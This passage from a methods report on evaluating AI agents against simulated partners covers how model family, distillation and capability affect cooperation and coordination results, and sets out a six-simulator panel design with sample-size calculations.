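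An agent trained against GPT-5 Nano would learn to defect every time, which is the best reply to that opponent. If Claude's pooled rates held in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, this agent would earn about 16 points against Claude, while an agent that always cooperated would earn about 28. Testing the agent against a second model family would reveal this weakness.

### Groups of siblings and mixed groups

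Few experiments directly compare same-family groups with mixed ones. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave models lists of options and asked them to pick the one that an unseen partner would pick. One list contained Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. People overwhelmingly chose Saturday night.

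Aharon and colleagues measured coordination as the probability that two randomly chosen players pick the same option, multiplied by the number of options. Random choice scores about 1, and perfect agreement on a list of five scores 5. On a set of questions first used in Nottingham, people clearly outperformed a mixed group of Llama, Qwen and GPT models. A group of only Llama models scored 2.50, higher than the 2.18 for people, and a group of only Qwen models scored 2.14. The researchers conclude that using one family substantially improves coordination because the answers vary less.

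Part of this improvement comes from agreement between answers from the same model. The Llama group pooled repeated answers from three models, so about a third of its random pairs came from a single model. In the mixed group, which had at least seven models, the share was at most about a seventh. The comparison would have to exclude these pairs to isolate the effect of family.

Models may also behave differently when they know who their partner is. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave models a score for how similar their partner was to them. The models responded very differently from one another, and the score could lead some of them to cooperate. When they judged similarity themselves from another model's reasoning, they consistently rated that model as highly similar. Test designers should therefore hide the name of the opponent's model, because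 an agent may treat an opponent it believes is related to it differently for reasons unrelated to how that opponent plays.

### Distillation and shared origins

Models from different developers can also be closely related. Developers train on much of the same web text, and some train a model on another model's output (distillation). *LLM See, LLM Do* (2024) reports that distillation makes the two models' preferences more alike, raising their agreement on which of two answers was better by as much as 13.2%. In Li and colleagues' table, a model that had learned from the judge's answers produced more than twice as much leakage as a model from the judge's own series. A distilled model can therefore be more closely related to the judge than a model from the same series, even if a different developer released it.

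Models from different companies may behave alike, as Writer's Palmyra series shows. Parikh found that Palmyra X5 and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B were each other's closest match. According to Writer's report on the next version, Palmyra x6, that model is based on GLM-5.2, which comes from another developer. Kim and colleagues had earlier noticed that Palmyra X V3 and Google's text-unicorn gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models. Similar answers don't prove a common origin, but a panel with Qwen3 and Palmyra X5 might include one kind of behaviour twice.

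Researchers may not get the model they asked for. Parikh checked 96 services that offered open models through OpenRouter, a website that passes requests on to different providers. The answers from 92 services matched the advertised model. One service that claimed to offer Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was serving Google's Gemma 4. A researcher who used it alongside another Google model would have reported results for two model families after testing only one.

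### Siblings that behave differently

Models from the same developer can cooperate at very different rates. OpenAI's models ranged from 1.5% to 53.7% and Google's from 8.3% to 56.8%, though the four larger Claude models all fell between 69.0% and 71.5%. Affonso still calls a model's developer the dominant predictor of how much it cooperates. GPT-4.1 usually returned cooperation and almost never forgave a defection, so an agent trained to defect against GPT-5 Nano would also do badly against GPT-4.1, even though OpenAI made both.

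The experiment may exaggerate some of the differences. Nine larger models, including those four Claude models, played only against fixed strategies, while the sixteen smaller ones also played one another. A model that returns cooperation will cooperate more often when its opponents do, so the two groups' cooperation rates aren't directly comparable.

Affonso also compared the words that models used to explain their moves. On average, models from different developers were 1.33 times as far apart as models from the same developer. Without Anthropic's models, the ratio fell to 1.0, so sharing a developer no longer made models more alike on average. Each OpenAI model in this analysis was closer to another developer's group than to its own.

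Variety within a model family can therefore matter more than which family is used. Suh and colleagues' simulators all came from one Qwen model, yet which of two assistants came out better depended on the simulator. In the LOGIGEN experiment, the agent got worse with GPT-4.1 while still doing well with DeepSeek. That result fits the case for adding a second family, but a different DeepSeek model might have exposed the same decline.

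### Shared manners and unequal strength

Choosing an opponent from another model family doesn't help if all assistants share the same habit. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that the mistakes of more capable models were more alike. In the Exploding Kittens study, the models from Alibaba and Google neglected the same strong move.

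Kim and colleagues simulated employers that each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interview at all. If the rankings had been random, only 0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.3% would have missed out, so the models' rankings were clearly not independent. Some applicants were presumably unsuitable for the job, so not all of the agreement between models was error.

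Assistants differ widely in cooperation games. Affonso's rates range from 1.5% to 71.5%. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) measured how cooperation changed as the payoffs grew. Across five models from five developers, the average correlation between these curves was −0.10, so there was no common pattern. Random noise in flat curves would also produce correlations near zero, so this is weaker evidence than Affonso's. Models that cooperate at different rates can still all write patient, well-organised messages that few customers would write.

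Changing the opponent's model family often changes its strength too, as in the game studies. Researchers can separate the two effects by including a weaker and a stronger model from each family, as long as the weaker models are about equally strong and the stronger models are too. They can check this beforehand by having every opponent play the same reference player or, for simulated customers, by auditing how often each one makes a critical error.

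### A panel of six simulators

A workable panel has two models from each of three families. Every simulator gets the same prompt and tasks, and the same code scores the results. Researchers use two of the families while they develop the agent, and run the third only after it is finished. They should choose families that behave differently in a short trial of the task itself, and record each model's exact version and provider.

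All the agents under comparison face all six simulators. Suppose that one agent is a trained version of the other, and that training raised its success rate by these invented amounts, in percentage points:

| Family | Weaker model | Stronger model | Family average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, used in training | +16 | +14 | +15 |
| Q, used in other development tests | +10 | +8 | +9 |
| R, held out | +4 | +2 | +3 |

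The mean gain is 9 points and the worst case is 2. The agent-by-family interaction, each family's average gain minus the mean gain, is +6 for P, 0 for Q and −6 for R. Reporting only the mean would hide how little the agent gained with the family it had never encountered. Models from the same family differ by only 2 points here, so family matters more than strength. If they differed by 12, family would explain little.

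The benefit of several families depends on how strongly the simulators' interactions with the agents correlate. If n simulators all correlate with one another at ρ, their average is only as informative as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent simulators. With a correlation of 0.5, six siblings count as about 1.7 simulators. If siblings correlate at 0.5 but models from different families at only 0.2, the panel of three families counts as about 2.6. That is a real improvement, but far from six. Three families are also too few to estimate how much families differ in general, so the result applies mainly to the families tested.

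### How many games the panel needs

The number of games depends on the smallest difference that researchers want to detect. For success rates p₁ and p₂, the number needed in each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 45% and 55%,

n = 7.84 × (0.2475 + 0.2475) / 0.01 ≈ 388

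or about 390 games per condition. With 200 games, a test would miss a real 10-point difference about half the time. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 1,560 games per condition, and a 20-point difference fewer than 100.

Testing two agents with six simulators takes 4,680 games if each agent-simulator pair needs 390. That would cost about $680 at the $0.145 per conversation that Barres and colleagues paid for τ²-bench. A team that only wants to compare the two agents' average scores could instead run 390 games per agent, 65 with each simulator, for a total of 780.

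Estimating the interaction takes more data because it compares two differences. To detect a gain that is 10 points larger with one family than with another, researchers need about 780 games for each agent with each family. The larger design provides that many, with two simulators per family and 390 games with each simulator. By the same standard, Bergemann and colleagues' bargaining tournament was large enough to compare individual pairings, because its five models, each playing both roles, formed 25 pairings with about 600 negotiations each.

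The formula assumes independent games. Giving both agents the same tasks can reduce the number of games needed. If their results on a task correlate at 0.3, about 270 games per condition are enough. Repeating a small set of tasks many times measures performance on those tasks precisely but gives less evidence about performance on new ones.

The worst case needs a further check because the lowest of six noisy results is usually too low. With 390 games per condition, each measured gain has a standard error of about 3.6 points. If the true gain were the same with all six simulators, the lowest measured gain would still be about 4.5 points below it on average. Researchers can correct for this by rerunning the worst pairing with new games and reporting the second result.
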